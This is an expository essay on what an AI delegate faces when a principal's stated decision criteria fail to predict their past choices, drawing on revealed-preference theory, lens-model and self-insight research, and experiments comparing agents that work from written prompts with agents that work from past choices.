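# What an AI delegate should do when a principal's stated criteria do not predict their choices

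## What the problem is and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that can take actions such as booking a flight, paying an invoice or awarding a contract. People who delegate a decision to an agent normally tell it what matters to them. Their past choices are also evidence of what they want, but can point to a different option than their stated criteria do. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have studied differences between what people say they prefer and what they choose since the 1930s. What an agent should do about these differences is a newer question, which an invented case can illustrate.

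The owner of a small firm tells an AI agent to choose between contractors' bids, weighting price at 50%, quality at 30% and delivery time at 20%. The agent can read the firm's files, which record 20 earlier choices by the owner, each between two bidders. In 14 of these, the owner had known one of the bidders for years, and chose that bidder 12 times. The instruction does not mention acquaintance. Two new bids have now arrived, one from a stranger and one from an old acquaintance.

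The owner is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf someone or something else decides. A firm, a family or a ministry can also be a principal, and then it may be unclear whose habits count as the principal's. The agent is the *delegate*, which decides or acts for the principal. Its *mandate* is what the owner has authorised it to do, including any limits and instructions. Here the mandate covers choosing between bids but leaves open whether the delegate may sign the contract, turn down both bidders or haggle.

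The *stated criteria* are the considerations, with their weights, that the principal says should decide a choice. In this example, they are price, quality and delivery time, weighted 50, 30 and 20. They are only part of the mandate. If the owner had also set a spending ceiling or asked to see each decision before it took effect, those instructions would have limited the delegate without describing what makes one bid better than another.

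The *record* consists of the principal's past choices and the options available each time. A list of 20 winning contractors would not be enough, because it would not show whom the owner had turned down, or at what price.

A *revealed driver* is a factor that predicts the principal's choices, whether or not the principal has named it. Acquaintance looks like one. Price, which the owner did name, may be another. A revealed driver need not influence the choices it predicts. Perhaps the contractors the owner knows also tend to bid low, in which case acquaintance would predict the winner even if the owner never considered it.

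For the same reason, 12 out of 14 does not by itself establish a *gap*, which means that the stated criteria predict the principal's choices less well than another available rule does. Here the other rule might be "take the bidder you know". If the owner's three weights, applied to the old bids, would have picked the owner's choice all 20 times, there is no gap. The definition is comparative because hardly anyone's stated criteria will predict every choice. People get tired, misread a bid, or toss a coin between two equally good ones.

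### Stated and revealed preference

The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed reading preferences from choices in 1938. Economists had once explained purchases by utility, meaning the pleasure a buyer expected from a good. Nobody could measure pleasure, so by the 1930s they had adopted the weaker assumption that buyers rank their options. Samuelson thought this change did not go far enough. If introspection cannot show how utility behaves, he argued, many will say that it cannot show how people trade one good against another either. He proposed to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Economists would define preference by choice and leave mental states out. Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that the theory's original purpose was to move the study of consumers entirely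 away from the mind and onto observable behaviour.

As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who takes one bundle of goods when another was also available, for example because it cost less, reveals a preference for the first over the second. Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. He assumed that an observer could see the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what they would buy at every combination of prices and income. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat took up the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases and worked out when such a list is compatible with the buyer maximising some utility function.

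The delegate has only a finite list of the owner's choices, and the axiom rules out nothing on that list. If each bid appeared once, in one pair, none of the 20 choices can contradict another, so any set of winners would satisfy the axiom. To learn from the record, the delegate has to describe the bids by their features and assume that the owner treated those features in roughly the same way from one tender to the next. Whoever chooses the features therefore decides whether the delegate can detect an effect of acquaintance.

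Most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preference as choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view in economics and psychology now seems to be that preferences are mental rankings, and Samuelson may have changed his mind later. Economists kept the more modest practice of inferring a person's ranking from their choices. A delegate needs only this practice, which treats a choice as possibly misleading evidence of what the owner wants.

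The other tradition is older by a few years. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) describes its method as "just asking". In 1931 the psychologist Leon Thurstone proposed to economists that people be asked questions such as how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good to them as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch, economists in the audience, doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour inside one, and most of their profession agreed for about 40 years. *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume that grew out of a Berkeley symposium between the two disciplines, says that economists mostly rejected direct questions, while psychologists made them their main method of measurement.

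Market researchers studying demand returned to asking people about their preferences with conjoint analysis, a family of surveys that break a product down into attributes. Early versions had people rank the attributes by importance and rate the levels of each. Firms used the answers to sort buyers into groups and aim their advertising, but Ben-Akiva and colleagues report that the answers were not reliable for predicting demand. From 1983 researchers therefore switched to showing people menus and asking which item they would take. A menu might list several paper towels, each with its price, number of sheets, absorbency, wet strength and brand. The analyst then worked out the weight of each attribute from people's choices. The owner's instruction, "Price 50%, quality 30%, delivery 20%", is a direct report of importance, the kind of stated preference that market researchers had found unreliable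 for predicting demand.

### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

A record of past choices is useful because the owner made them with the firm's own money at stake, and because they can reflect considerations the owner never thought to write down. But each choice depends on what the owner believed and what was on offer, as well as on what the owner wanted. The owner may have expected known contractors to finish on time, and might drop them on learning otherwise. The other options available can also change what an option means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who stays at a friend's house when the alternatives are tea or going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers tea or cocaine. An observer who knew only about the first choice would wrongly expect the visitor to stay the second time. A record also cannot show preferences between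 options that the person never had to choose between. If no known bidder ever cost 30% more than a stranger, the owner's files cannot show what the owner would do when one does.

Asking people what they prefer can cover a case that has not yet arisen, which is why transport planners took it up. *Forecasting issues in stated preference survey research* (Bradley and Kroes) gives the example of the Channel Tunnel, a new route for which past behaviour could not provide all the information a forecast needed. A principal can also explain a reason, set a limit, or announce an intention to behave differently from now on, none of which can be read from past choices, however many there are. In principle a statement can be as precise as anyone likes, whereas a limited number of choices usually fits many different preferences, as *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) points out.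 However, people may not report their preferences accurately, and the wording of a question can sway them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) lists both among the method's drawbacks.

The gap between what people say they would choose and what they do choose varies by field and by what is measured. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with choices that had real or more realistic stakes. Studies of health decisions often found a negligible difference, while sizeable differences were widespread in consumer and transport research, and results in environmental studies were mixed. Many studies also found that people misjudged how much they would pay in total, or whether they would buy at all,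 but not the rates at which they would trade one attribute against another.

That last finding gives the owner's instruction little support, even though the instruction is about trade-offs, because the rates that held up came from people choosing items from hypothetical menus, and the owner has made no such choices. The review also describes two experiments by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter. Hypothetical and real payments differed when the money went to a wildlife campaign, but not significantly when it bought a voucher. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter attributed this to people's wish to present a good image of themselves, which leads them to overstate what they would pay when the good has an ethical side. An owner who feels that contracts ought to go to the best bid has a similar reason to leave acquaintance with a bidder off the list of criteria, quite possibly without noticing.

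### Why an AI delegate makes the problem sharper

Employers have always given their buyers imperfect instructions, but a human buyer who has worked with the owner for a few years knows roughly what they leave out and can ask. An AI delegate starts from the written instructions. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may choose an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but did not think to rule out, and the ticket may be non-refundable. The agent has no goals of its own that conflict with the traveller's, so the harm comes entirely from what the traveller left unsaid.

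The delegate's access to the record has changed more. Nobody used to read through years of messages, invoices and tender files before choosing a roofer, but an agent can do it in minutes, and developers now build agents that keep histories of earlier interactions for this purpose. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of such systems, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate explicit preferences, which users specify directly, from implicit ones, which the system infers from behaviour or context. They write that explicit preferences are often highly informative but sparse, so developers frequently turn to implicit ones. Such a delegate could detect the owner's leaning towards acquaintances before the owner does. It would then hold a fact about its principal that the principal has never stated, may not know, and might dispute.

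The third difference is that the delegate makes the same kind of decision repeatedly without supervision. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined millions of interactions with its models and its coding agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users moved towards approving the agent's actions automatically instead of checking each one. They also interrupted more often when something looked unusual, which should help them catch mistakes that look unusual. But a contract that goes to a reasonable bidder looks normal whether the delegate followed the three weights or the owner's old habit. Someone would have to compare many awards to see which rule the delegate was following, and the firm would already have signed those contracts.

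### What the principal wants and what the delegate may do

The bidding case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which of the two new bidders the owner wants, all things considered. This is a question of evidence, and the instruction, the record and anything the owner said if asked would all help answer it. The second is on what grounds the delegate may award the contract, which is a question of authority. Even if the record made it almost certain that the owner would pick the old acquaintance, the instruction would still list only price, quality and delivery time. The delegate could also have clear authorisation to use the three weights and still have good reason to doubt that the owner would be happy with the result.

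Engineers who design payment systems for AI agents have had to separate the two questions. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, has pointed out that today's payment infrastructure assumes a human is present at the checkout. It offers limited support for delegating authority to software or for providing verifiable evidence of what the user intended. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open protocol meant to fill this gap. Its designers ask separately how anyone can verify that a user gave an agent authority for a particular purchase and how a merchant can be sure that the agent's request reflects the user's true intent.

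The protocol establishes an agent's authority with a signed digital document, which its designers also call a mandate, in a narrower sense than the one above. The shopping agent works out what the user wants it to do, fills in the document and obtains a signature, and the merchant receives cryptographic proof that the agent may buy. The AP2 specification treats how the agent works out what the user wants as outside its scope. Under this scheme, the traveller from Melbourne could sign for the ticket with the long layover, and the merchant's proof would be valid. An agent that had learned from old bookings how much the traveller hates airports would have better evidence of the traveller's wishes, but it would not have a signature for the more expensive flight.

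## Testing whether stated criteria predict choices

A delegate can check whether the owner's habits really differ from the owner's instruction before deciding which to follow. The firm's files are enough for a first test, which takes little arithmetic. It is harder to decide what to count and to avoid drawing too strong a conclusion from 20 choices.

### Scoring the record

The delegate first lists both bids in each of the 20 tenders, with the price, quality rating and delivery time that the owner could have seen when choosing. It leaves out a contractor's later bankruptcy and any bid the owner had already rejected for lack of insurance.

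The delegate then scores every bid by the stated weights. This takes judgment, because the instruction gives weights but no scale. Suppose one contractor bids $40,000 and has a quality rating of 6 out of 10, another bids $44,000 and has a 9, and both promise the same date. One method gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and scores each other bid by the ratio of the lowest price to its own, so the second bid gets 91. The quality ratings convert to 60 and 90 points. With price weighted at 50% and quality at 30%, the more expensive bid wins by about four and a half points. Another method gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the most expensive 0, and then the cheaper bid wins by 41. The owner's instruction is compatible with both methods. A delegate that tries several scales and keeps whichever fits the record best is no longer testing what the owner said, so it should choose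 a scale first, ideally one the firm already uses.

Next it counts how often the owner took the higher-scoring bid and compares that with chance. In the bidding case this happened 11 times out of 20, or 55%. Tossing a coin between two bidders would get 10 right on average, and would get 11 or more right about 41% of the time. If every tender had drawn five bidders, random picks would average only four, and 11 would be far better than chance. The rule "always take the cheaper bid" is also worth testing. If it predicted the owner's choices better than the three weights, the owner might care less about quality and delivery than the instruction suggests, and acquaintance might have nothing to do with it.

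Finally, the delegate needs a rival rule. The files suggest that the principal chooses the known bidder if there is one and otherwise follows the stated weights. This rule correctly predicts 17 of the 20 choices.

| Past choices | Stated weights: correct | Known-bidder rule: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 with a known bidder | 6 | 12 |
| 6 without a known bidder | 5 | 5 |
| All 20 | 11 (55%) | 17 (85%) |
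| 95% interval for the total | 34% to 74% | 64% to 95% |

The intervals show the range of long-run success rates reasonably compatible with each count. Both are wide because there are only 20 choices. In the table, the stated weights predict choices well when both bidders are strangers, although there are only six such choices. When one bidder is an acquaintance, they do slightly worse than a coin flip.

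### Why 17 against 11 does not prove a gap

The two rules predict the same bidder in 12 of the 20 choices, so only the other eight can help distinguish between them. In all eight, the stated weights favoured the stranger, but the owner chose the acquaintance seven times and the stranger once. If the two rules were equally good, each of these choices would be like a coin toss, and a split of 7 to 1 or 8 to 0, in either direction, would occur in 18 of the 256 possible sequences. This gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

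The evidence is weaker than 0.07 suggests, because the delegate thought of the rule after looking at the choices. If it had tried ten independent rules that were no better than chance, each disagreeing with the stated weights on eight choices, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would beat the weights by 7 to 1 or better. A firm's files would supply far more than ten possible rules, based on details such as the distance to the contractor's yard, the size of the contractor's firm, or which employee forwarded the bid.

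A match rate counts only choices that were not used to build the rule, so the 85% is not a match rate. The 55% does qualify if the delegate fixed its scales in advance, because the weights came from the owner rather than from the files.

When a rule contains numbers estimated from the record, analysts often test it on choices they held back. They fit the rule to 19 choices, predict the twentieth, and repeat this until each choice has been left out once. This guards against estimates that fit the known choices but predict new ones poorly. It does not help with the known-bidder rule, which has no numbers to estimate and which the delegate picked after seeing all 20 choices. For a fair estimate of accuracy, the analyst would have to repeat the whole search for a rule each time, without the held-back choice.

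A cleaner test is to write the rule down now and try it on choices the delegate has not seen. These could come from older tenders in an unopened archive or from future ones. At the old rate of eight disagreements in 20, the delegate would need about 30 new tenders to collect 12 disagreements, and a 10 to 2 split among those would give a p-value of about 0.04. The owner would also have to decide the new tenders personally, because the record of the owner's choices stops growing once the delegate starts awarding contracts.

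It also matters who the acquaintances are. If the same roofer was the known bidder in nine of the 14 tenders, the files contain more evidence about that roofer, and much less about acquaintance in general, than they would if each tender had a different known bidder.

A delegate would also be making a mistake if it ignored a 7 to 1 split because it missed a conventional significance threshold. The split justifies looking further, but not starting to award contracts based on acquaintance.

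### Policy capturing and the lens model

Psychologists have a more systematic way of finding the rule behind someone's judgments, called *policy capturing*. They present a person with many cases that differ in known features, or cues, record the judgment on each, and run a regression, which finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments from the cues. For ratings, the model is:

Yₛ = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + eₛ

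Yₛ is the person's judgment, each X is a cue, each b is the weight the person appears to give that cue, and eₛ is whatever the cues leave unexplained. For choices between two bids, the analyst uses the differences between the bids as cues and predicts the probability that the person takes the first one. The analyst can add acquaintance as another X, equal to 1 for a known bidder and 0 for a stranger. A gap between the stated criteria and the choices would then appear as a substantial weight on acquaintance, or as weights on the other three cues far from the proportions 50, 30 and 20.

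An experiment on language models gives some idea of how many choices it takes to estimate a decision-maker's weights, because the true weights were known. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose for 100 imaginary characters, each with five randomly generated weights for attributes such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers then fitted weights to 50 new choices per character. The fitted weights correlated with the true ones at 0.84 and 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and some of the shortfall may reflect what the models had failed to learn. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.54 and 0.50. Regression therefore came fairly close to the true weights, but it had 50 choices from a decision-maker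 that doesn't tire. Twenty choices by a busy owner are too few to determine four weights, so the delegate learns more from a record that short by comparing two or three simple rules fixed beforehand.

Policy capturing is one half of a larger scheme, the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. The other half concerns the thing the person is trying to judge. An owner choosing contractors is presumably trying to predict who will do the job well, and the analyst can regress how jobs turned out on the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the equation that joins the two halves:

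rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)]

On the left, rₐ is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes, which measures the person's accuracy. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcomes. Rₛ measures how well they predict the person's judgments, and is usually read as how consistently the person applies a rule. G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, and is high when the person weights the cues in much the way that best predicts the outcomes. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained, and it rises above zero if, for example, the person uses relevant information that the analyst left out.

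Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the earlier version, average accuracy was 0.55, average G was 0.81, and average Rₛ was 0.80. These figures measure how good people's judgments are, but not how well people know their own weights, since nothing in the equation comes from asking them.

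The equation still helps interpret the owner's record. An Rₛ of 0.80 means even the best-fitting weights leave roughly a third of the variation in a typical person's judgments unexplained. Some of that variation will come from the person's own lapses. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that people's fitted rules, applied with perfect consistency, would have correlated with the outcomes at 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people's actual judgments.

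C is more relevant to the acquaintances. It averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or infer the cues, against 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Karelaia and Hogarth took the first difference as a sign that people were relying on information the investigators had not included. The owner may be doing the same. If the contractors chosen against the stated weights went on to do unusually good work, the owner probably knew something about them that is not in the files. The delegate could check for this, but only roughly, because the files contain no results for losing bidders.

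### How well people know their own weights

Given a long line of research, it would not be surprising if the owner's 50, 30 and 20 misdescribed the owner's choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When people explain a judgment, they tend to rely on a theory of what ought to have influenced it, and they are right when the theory happens to be right. *Capability Development and Decision Incongruence in Strategic Opportunity Pursuit* (Mitchell and Shepherd, 2012) also recounts an early reply by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, who thought it more useful to ask when people can report on their mental processes than whether they can.

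Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of the evidence on weights among work showing that the weights people report only partly match those recovered from their judgments. Experience does not seem to remove the mismatch. Zacharakis and Meyer (1998), in *A lack of insight*, used the lens model to study venture capitalists and concluded that they did not have strong insight into their own decisions, especially when they had a lot of information to consider, as they do when they invest.

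Recognising a policy is easier than describing one, so a gentler test is to ask people to pick out their own policy from a set. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, contributed to research using this test. Chen and colleagues cite their work for the conclusion that self-insight is real but partial, and depends on how researchers measure it. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a study in which 32 British family doctors tried to find their own prescribing policy among those of their colleagues. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated than the one statisticians had fitted to their prescriptions. A doctor can fail to recognise their own stated policy without being ignorant of how they prescribe, so failing this test need not mean poor self-insight.

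*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) compared people's stated criteria for choosing a school with the choices they made. Participants made 14 choices, each among three hypothetical high schools that differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to the choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high-school-aged children were no better at reporting their weights than a mixed group of parents and non-parents.

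Cash and Oppenheimer added a check that is missing from much of the older work. They simulated respondents who chose exactly according to the weights the real participants had stated, then put the simulated choices through the same fitting procedure. Even with this perfect self-knowledge, the stated and fitted weights had a correlation of only about 0.77 to 0.79. The gap between that and 1 is measurement error, so only a shortfall below that range can count against the participants. Although the participants' self-insight was mediocre, their stated and fitted weights would have led to different schools in only 16% to 21% of choices.

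Research on partner choice has produced similarly mixed results. In a large study across many countries, published in 2025, Paul Eastwick and colleagues found that people preferred partners who matched their stated ideals, but that matching on any single trait had a very small effect.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing homes to rent could report their own criteria much more accurately than experts expected. Participants made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes, and 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch a trailer for one of the films they chose.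 Morris and colleagues also described the rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Senior faculty guessed lowest, at 0.32.

People might name their own weights accurately just by watching themselves choose, or by knowing what most people look for in a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of a new group of participants all 100 choices made by one earlier participant, and paid them according to how accurately they could name that person's weights. The observers' correlations were lower than those of the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The people who had made the choices evidently knew something that the observers could not see in them. This is a reason for a delegate not to treat the record of its principal's choices as complete.

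### Why the studies disagree

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares two reconstructions of how the person chooses, one that a statistician infers from the choices and one that the person gives when asked. An error in either can cause a mismatch, and much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the statistician's reconstruction.

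Older studies of these choices typically assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only about 40% of their participants did so. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding by a single attribute, or noting which home was better on each attribute without considering by how much. If someone decides by size alone and says so, a regression that assumes graded weights for every attribute can make a truthful report look wrong. Morris and colleagues fitted six possible methods to each person's choices and identified the most likely one.

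The shortcuts also made it easier for participants to give accurate reports. About half of the participants in the rental studies relied on a single attribute, and they could reach a correlation near 1 by naming it. Excluding these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. For films, only 15% of participants relied on one attribute, and excluding them lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.52.

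Fourteen choices give a noisier estimate of a person's weights than 100 would, even with good statistical methods. Errors in the fitted weights lower the correlation whether or not the person's stated criteria are accurate. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* reports a related problem in the wider lens-model literature, where earlier meta-analyses had not properly corrected for measurement error.

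The headline correlations of 0.80 and 0.52 also measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. For each attribute, Cash and Oppenheimer tested whether the people who said it mattered more to them were the ones whose choices it influenced more. For each person, Morris and colleagues tested whether the attributes that person ranked high were the ones that influenced their choices more. Someone who knows only that rent matters more to everybody than the colour of the door would do reasonably well on the second measure. That knowledge would not help on the first, which depends on how people differ from one another. The observers' lower scores show that such common knowledge does not fully explain the result from Morris and colleagues.

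The tasks differed too. Morris and colleagues showed people every attribute in a table, made them wait seven seconds before each choice, and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A venture capitalist reading a business plan has none of this help. Even with it, only 35% to 47% of people correctly identified the whole combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

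The evidence suggests that people can often report what influenced their choices when the attributes are explicit, the choices are recent and the analyst fits the right kind of rule. Their reports become less accurate as fewer of these conditions hold, and few hold for the owner. The owner gave the 50, 30 and 20 as an instruction for future choices, and nobody asked the owner to explain the 20 tender choices straight after they were made. Participants in the experiments also rated attributes that the researchers had listed, so even a correlation of 0.86 does not show whether people would think to list the right attributes themselves. Morris and colleagues warn that people may report less accurately on their social choices, which could well include favouring an acquaintance.

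### When the analyst measures the wrong thing

All of these tests assume that the analyst's measure of an attribute, such as quality, matches what the person meant by it. Chen and colleagues show how much can depend on that assumption. They used PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, in which people recruited online rated answers from AI chatbots. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI's answers be factual, safe, creative, helpful and so on. They then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven attributes, 1,396 people and 29,347 answers. It compares answers to the same prompt rated by the same person, so the difficulty of the question and the harshness of the rater can't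 explain why one answer scored higher than another.

Chen and colleagues asked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority, relative to the others, also rewarded it more in their ratings. They measured each attribute in three ways:

- A *text proxy* is a single quantity computed from the answer. For "factual and informative" it was the density of numbers and capitalised words. For "safe" it was the number of cautionary phrases.
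- A *lens composite* combines 12 text features, including length and formatting, with weights fitted to predict how good people thought their chosen answers were on that attribute.
- A *perceived profile* ignores the text of the particular answer. It is the average rating that other participants gave to the model behind the answer on that attribute.

The average link between stated priorities and ratings was 0.00 rating points with text proxies, 0.33 with lens composites and 0.85 with perceived profiles. The 0.85 means that if one person's priority for an attribute was a standard deviation higher than another's, each standard deviation of that attribute added about 0.85 more points to the first person's rating. An analyst who used only text proxies would have concluded that people's stated priorities had nothing to do with what they reward, but measuring the attributes by human perceptions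 leads to a different conclusion for the same people, ratings and priorities.

The proxies failed because answers with more numbers and names hardly seemed more factual to people, and cautionary phrases hardly affected how safe an answer seemed. Longer answers did seem more factual. The result for profiles depended on matching each priority with its own attribute, not just on everyone liking the better models. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile of a different attribute, the link averaged −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing in the same kind of analysis.

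There is good evidence that the size of a gap depends on the measure, but weaker evidence about why. Chen and colleagues added the three-way comparison after writing their analysis plan, although they had planned the profile analysis as a secondary check. They built the profiles from one half of the participants and tested them on the other. The difference between profiles and text proxies was statistically clear, but neither differed clearly from the composites in between. Some of the profiles' advantage may come from averaging over many raters, which makes them less noisy than a measure of a single answer. A model rated highly on one attribute also tended to be rated highly on the others.

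Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey never mentioned it, so it would be wrong to conclude that stated priorities explain most of what people reward. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with the 0.85 above. Participants who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave less weight to length in their other conversations, and this held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. The relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about how much weight a participant gave to length. For a delegate, an old email complaining that a contractor was three weeks late may therefore be a better guide to the principal's choices than the word "delivery" in a list of criteria, although Chen and colleagues showed this only for length.

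Chen and colleagues also predicted choices that had not been used to fit the model, as the owner's delegate would need to do. A model of what participants in general liked ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. None of four ways of adding a person's stated priorities detectably improved on this. The most useful personal information, the written comments, added 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. A person's own ratings did not help much either. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only about 0.02. Simulations showed that the correlation would be this low even if people differed consistently by as much as the full dataset suggested, because about six conversations per person were too few to measure the differences.

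The owner's files could contain both problems at once. Suppose a clerk filled in the quality column from certificates and references. By quality, the owner may mean how a roof holds up after two winters, and may know this only about contractors the firm has used before. The instruction could then describe the owner's choices accurately, but the stated weights would still predict only 11 of the 20 because the delegate had applied them to the wrong quality ratings. Acquaintance would appear to drive the choices because it stood in for a quality rating that nobody had written down.

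Before reporting a gap, the delegate can check whether the clerk's quality ratings explain it. It could ask site managers who have seen the contractors' work to rate the contractors, replace the clerk's ratings with theirs, and count the correct predictions again without changing the owner's weights. If the stated weights then predicted 16 of the 20 choices, most of the apparent gap would have come from the clerk's ratings. If they still predicted 11, bad quality data would be a less likely explanation, and the delegate would have good reason to test the known-bidder rule on new choices.

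## How well AI delegates predict choices from instructions, interviews and past decisions

The owner's delegate could work from the written instruction, an interview with the owner, or the 20 past tenders. Researchers have tested all three on other kinds of decisions by giving an AI model information about a person and measuring how often it matches that person's new choices.

A match rate means little unless it is compared with the rate the same model achieves when it knows nothing about the person. Almost everyone who hires a roofer prefers a lower price, better work and an earlier date, so a delegate with no information about this owner would still often pick the bid the owner would choose. The difference between the two rates shows how much the information about the owner improves the predictions.

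### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Ellis and Huang report an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each person first made 13 choices between two lotteries. One lottery might pay a guaranteed sum, and the other might offer an 80% chance of a larger one. Next, they wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose such lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing it and could look back at their 13 choices. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to score the agents. They had a reason to take each step seriously because their bonus came from a lottery that either they or one of the agents had picked.

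For each person, Ellis and Huang gave one agent the 13 choices and another the prompt, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried some variations. The table gives the average match rate on the new choices.

| What the predictor had to work with | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices, both from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
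| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, using an economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

The agent given the person's 13 choices predicted better than the agent given the person's own prompt. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but it is small, about one extra correct prediction in 33. Compared with having no information about the person, having the choices added about one correct prediction in 11. Both agents were nearly always right about the two easy pairs in each set, where one lottery was plainly better. On the other 11 pairs, the agent with the choices was right about 70% of the time and the agent with the prompt about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

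The economic model in the last row describes each person's attitude to risk with a single number, r. In its usual form, a sum of money x is worth x¹⁻ʳ/(1 − r) to the person, so a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. Ellis and Huang found the r that best fitted each person's first 13 choices, allowing for random error, and used it to predict the next 13. The model and Claude predicted those choices about equally well. Claude apparently read the record competently, and many of the remaining errors may have come from people's inconsistency or the short record.

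The agent did as well with two choices as with a prompt when the choices came from harder pairs of lotteries, and further choices added less and less. Nearly everyone picks the same lottery in an easy pair, so the agent did worse with two easy choices than with the prompt. In the owner's files, a tender in which one bid was cheaper, better and faster than the other is like an easy pair. The delegate will learn more from tenders in which the owner had to give something up.

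People could see their choices on the screen as they wrote, so their prompts could have been as informative as the choices. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude the same choices and writing instructions, its descriptions predicted significantly better than people's own, and about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for people's. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model reached only 71% using its own descriptions but 74% using Claude's. A delegate could therefore turn the owner's past choices into a page of prose with little loss of predictive accuracy, and the owner could read and correct it.

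### What happened when the two inputs disagreed

The agent with the choices and the agent with the prompt made different predictions a quarter of the time. Each pair had only two lotteries, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The agent with the choices was three percentage points more accurate overall, which means it was right in about 56 of every 100 disagreements and the agent with the prompt in about 44.

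Ellis and Huang also gave a single agent both kinds of information. In these cases, the agent followed the prompt 67% of the time when it ran on Claude and 49% of the time when it ran on GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang think this fits what is known about how the two companies train their models, since Anthropic's method explicitly prioritizes goals that a user states. Two delegates with the same instruction and the same files could choose different bidders because different companies built their models. The figures don't establish what a delegate should do in a conflict.

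The choices predicted better for 46% of people and the prompt for 28%, with 27% tied. Chance would produce nearly the same split if everyone were alike, so the split does not show that some people convey their preferences better through choices and others through a prompt. Suppose that, for every person, the agents disagree on a quarter of the 13 questions on average, and the choices give the better prediction in 56% of those disagreements. The choices would then predict better for about 47% of people and worse for 31%, with 22% tied.

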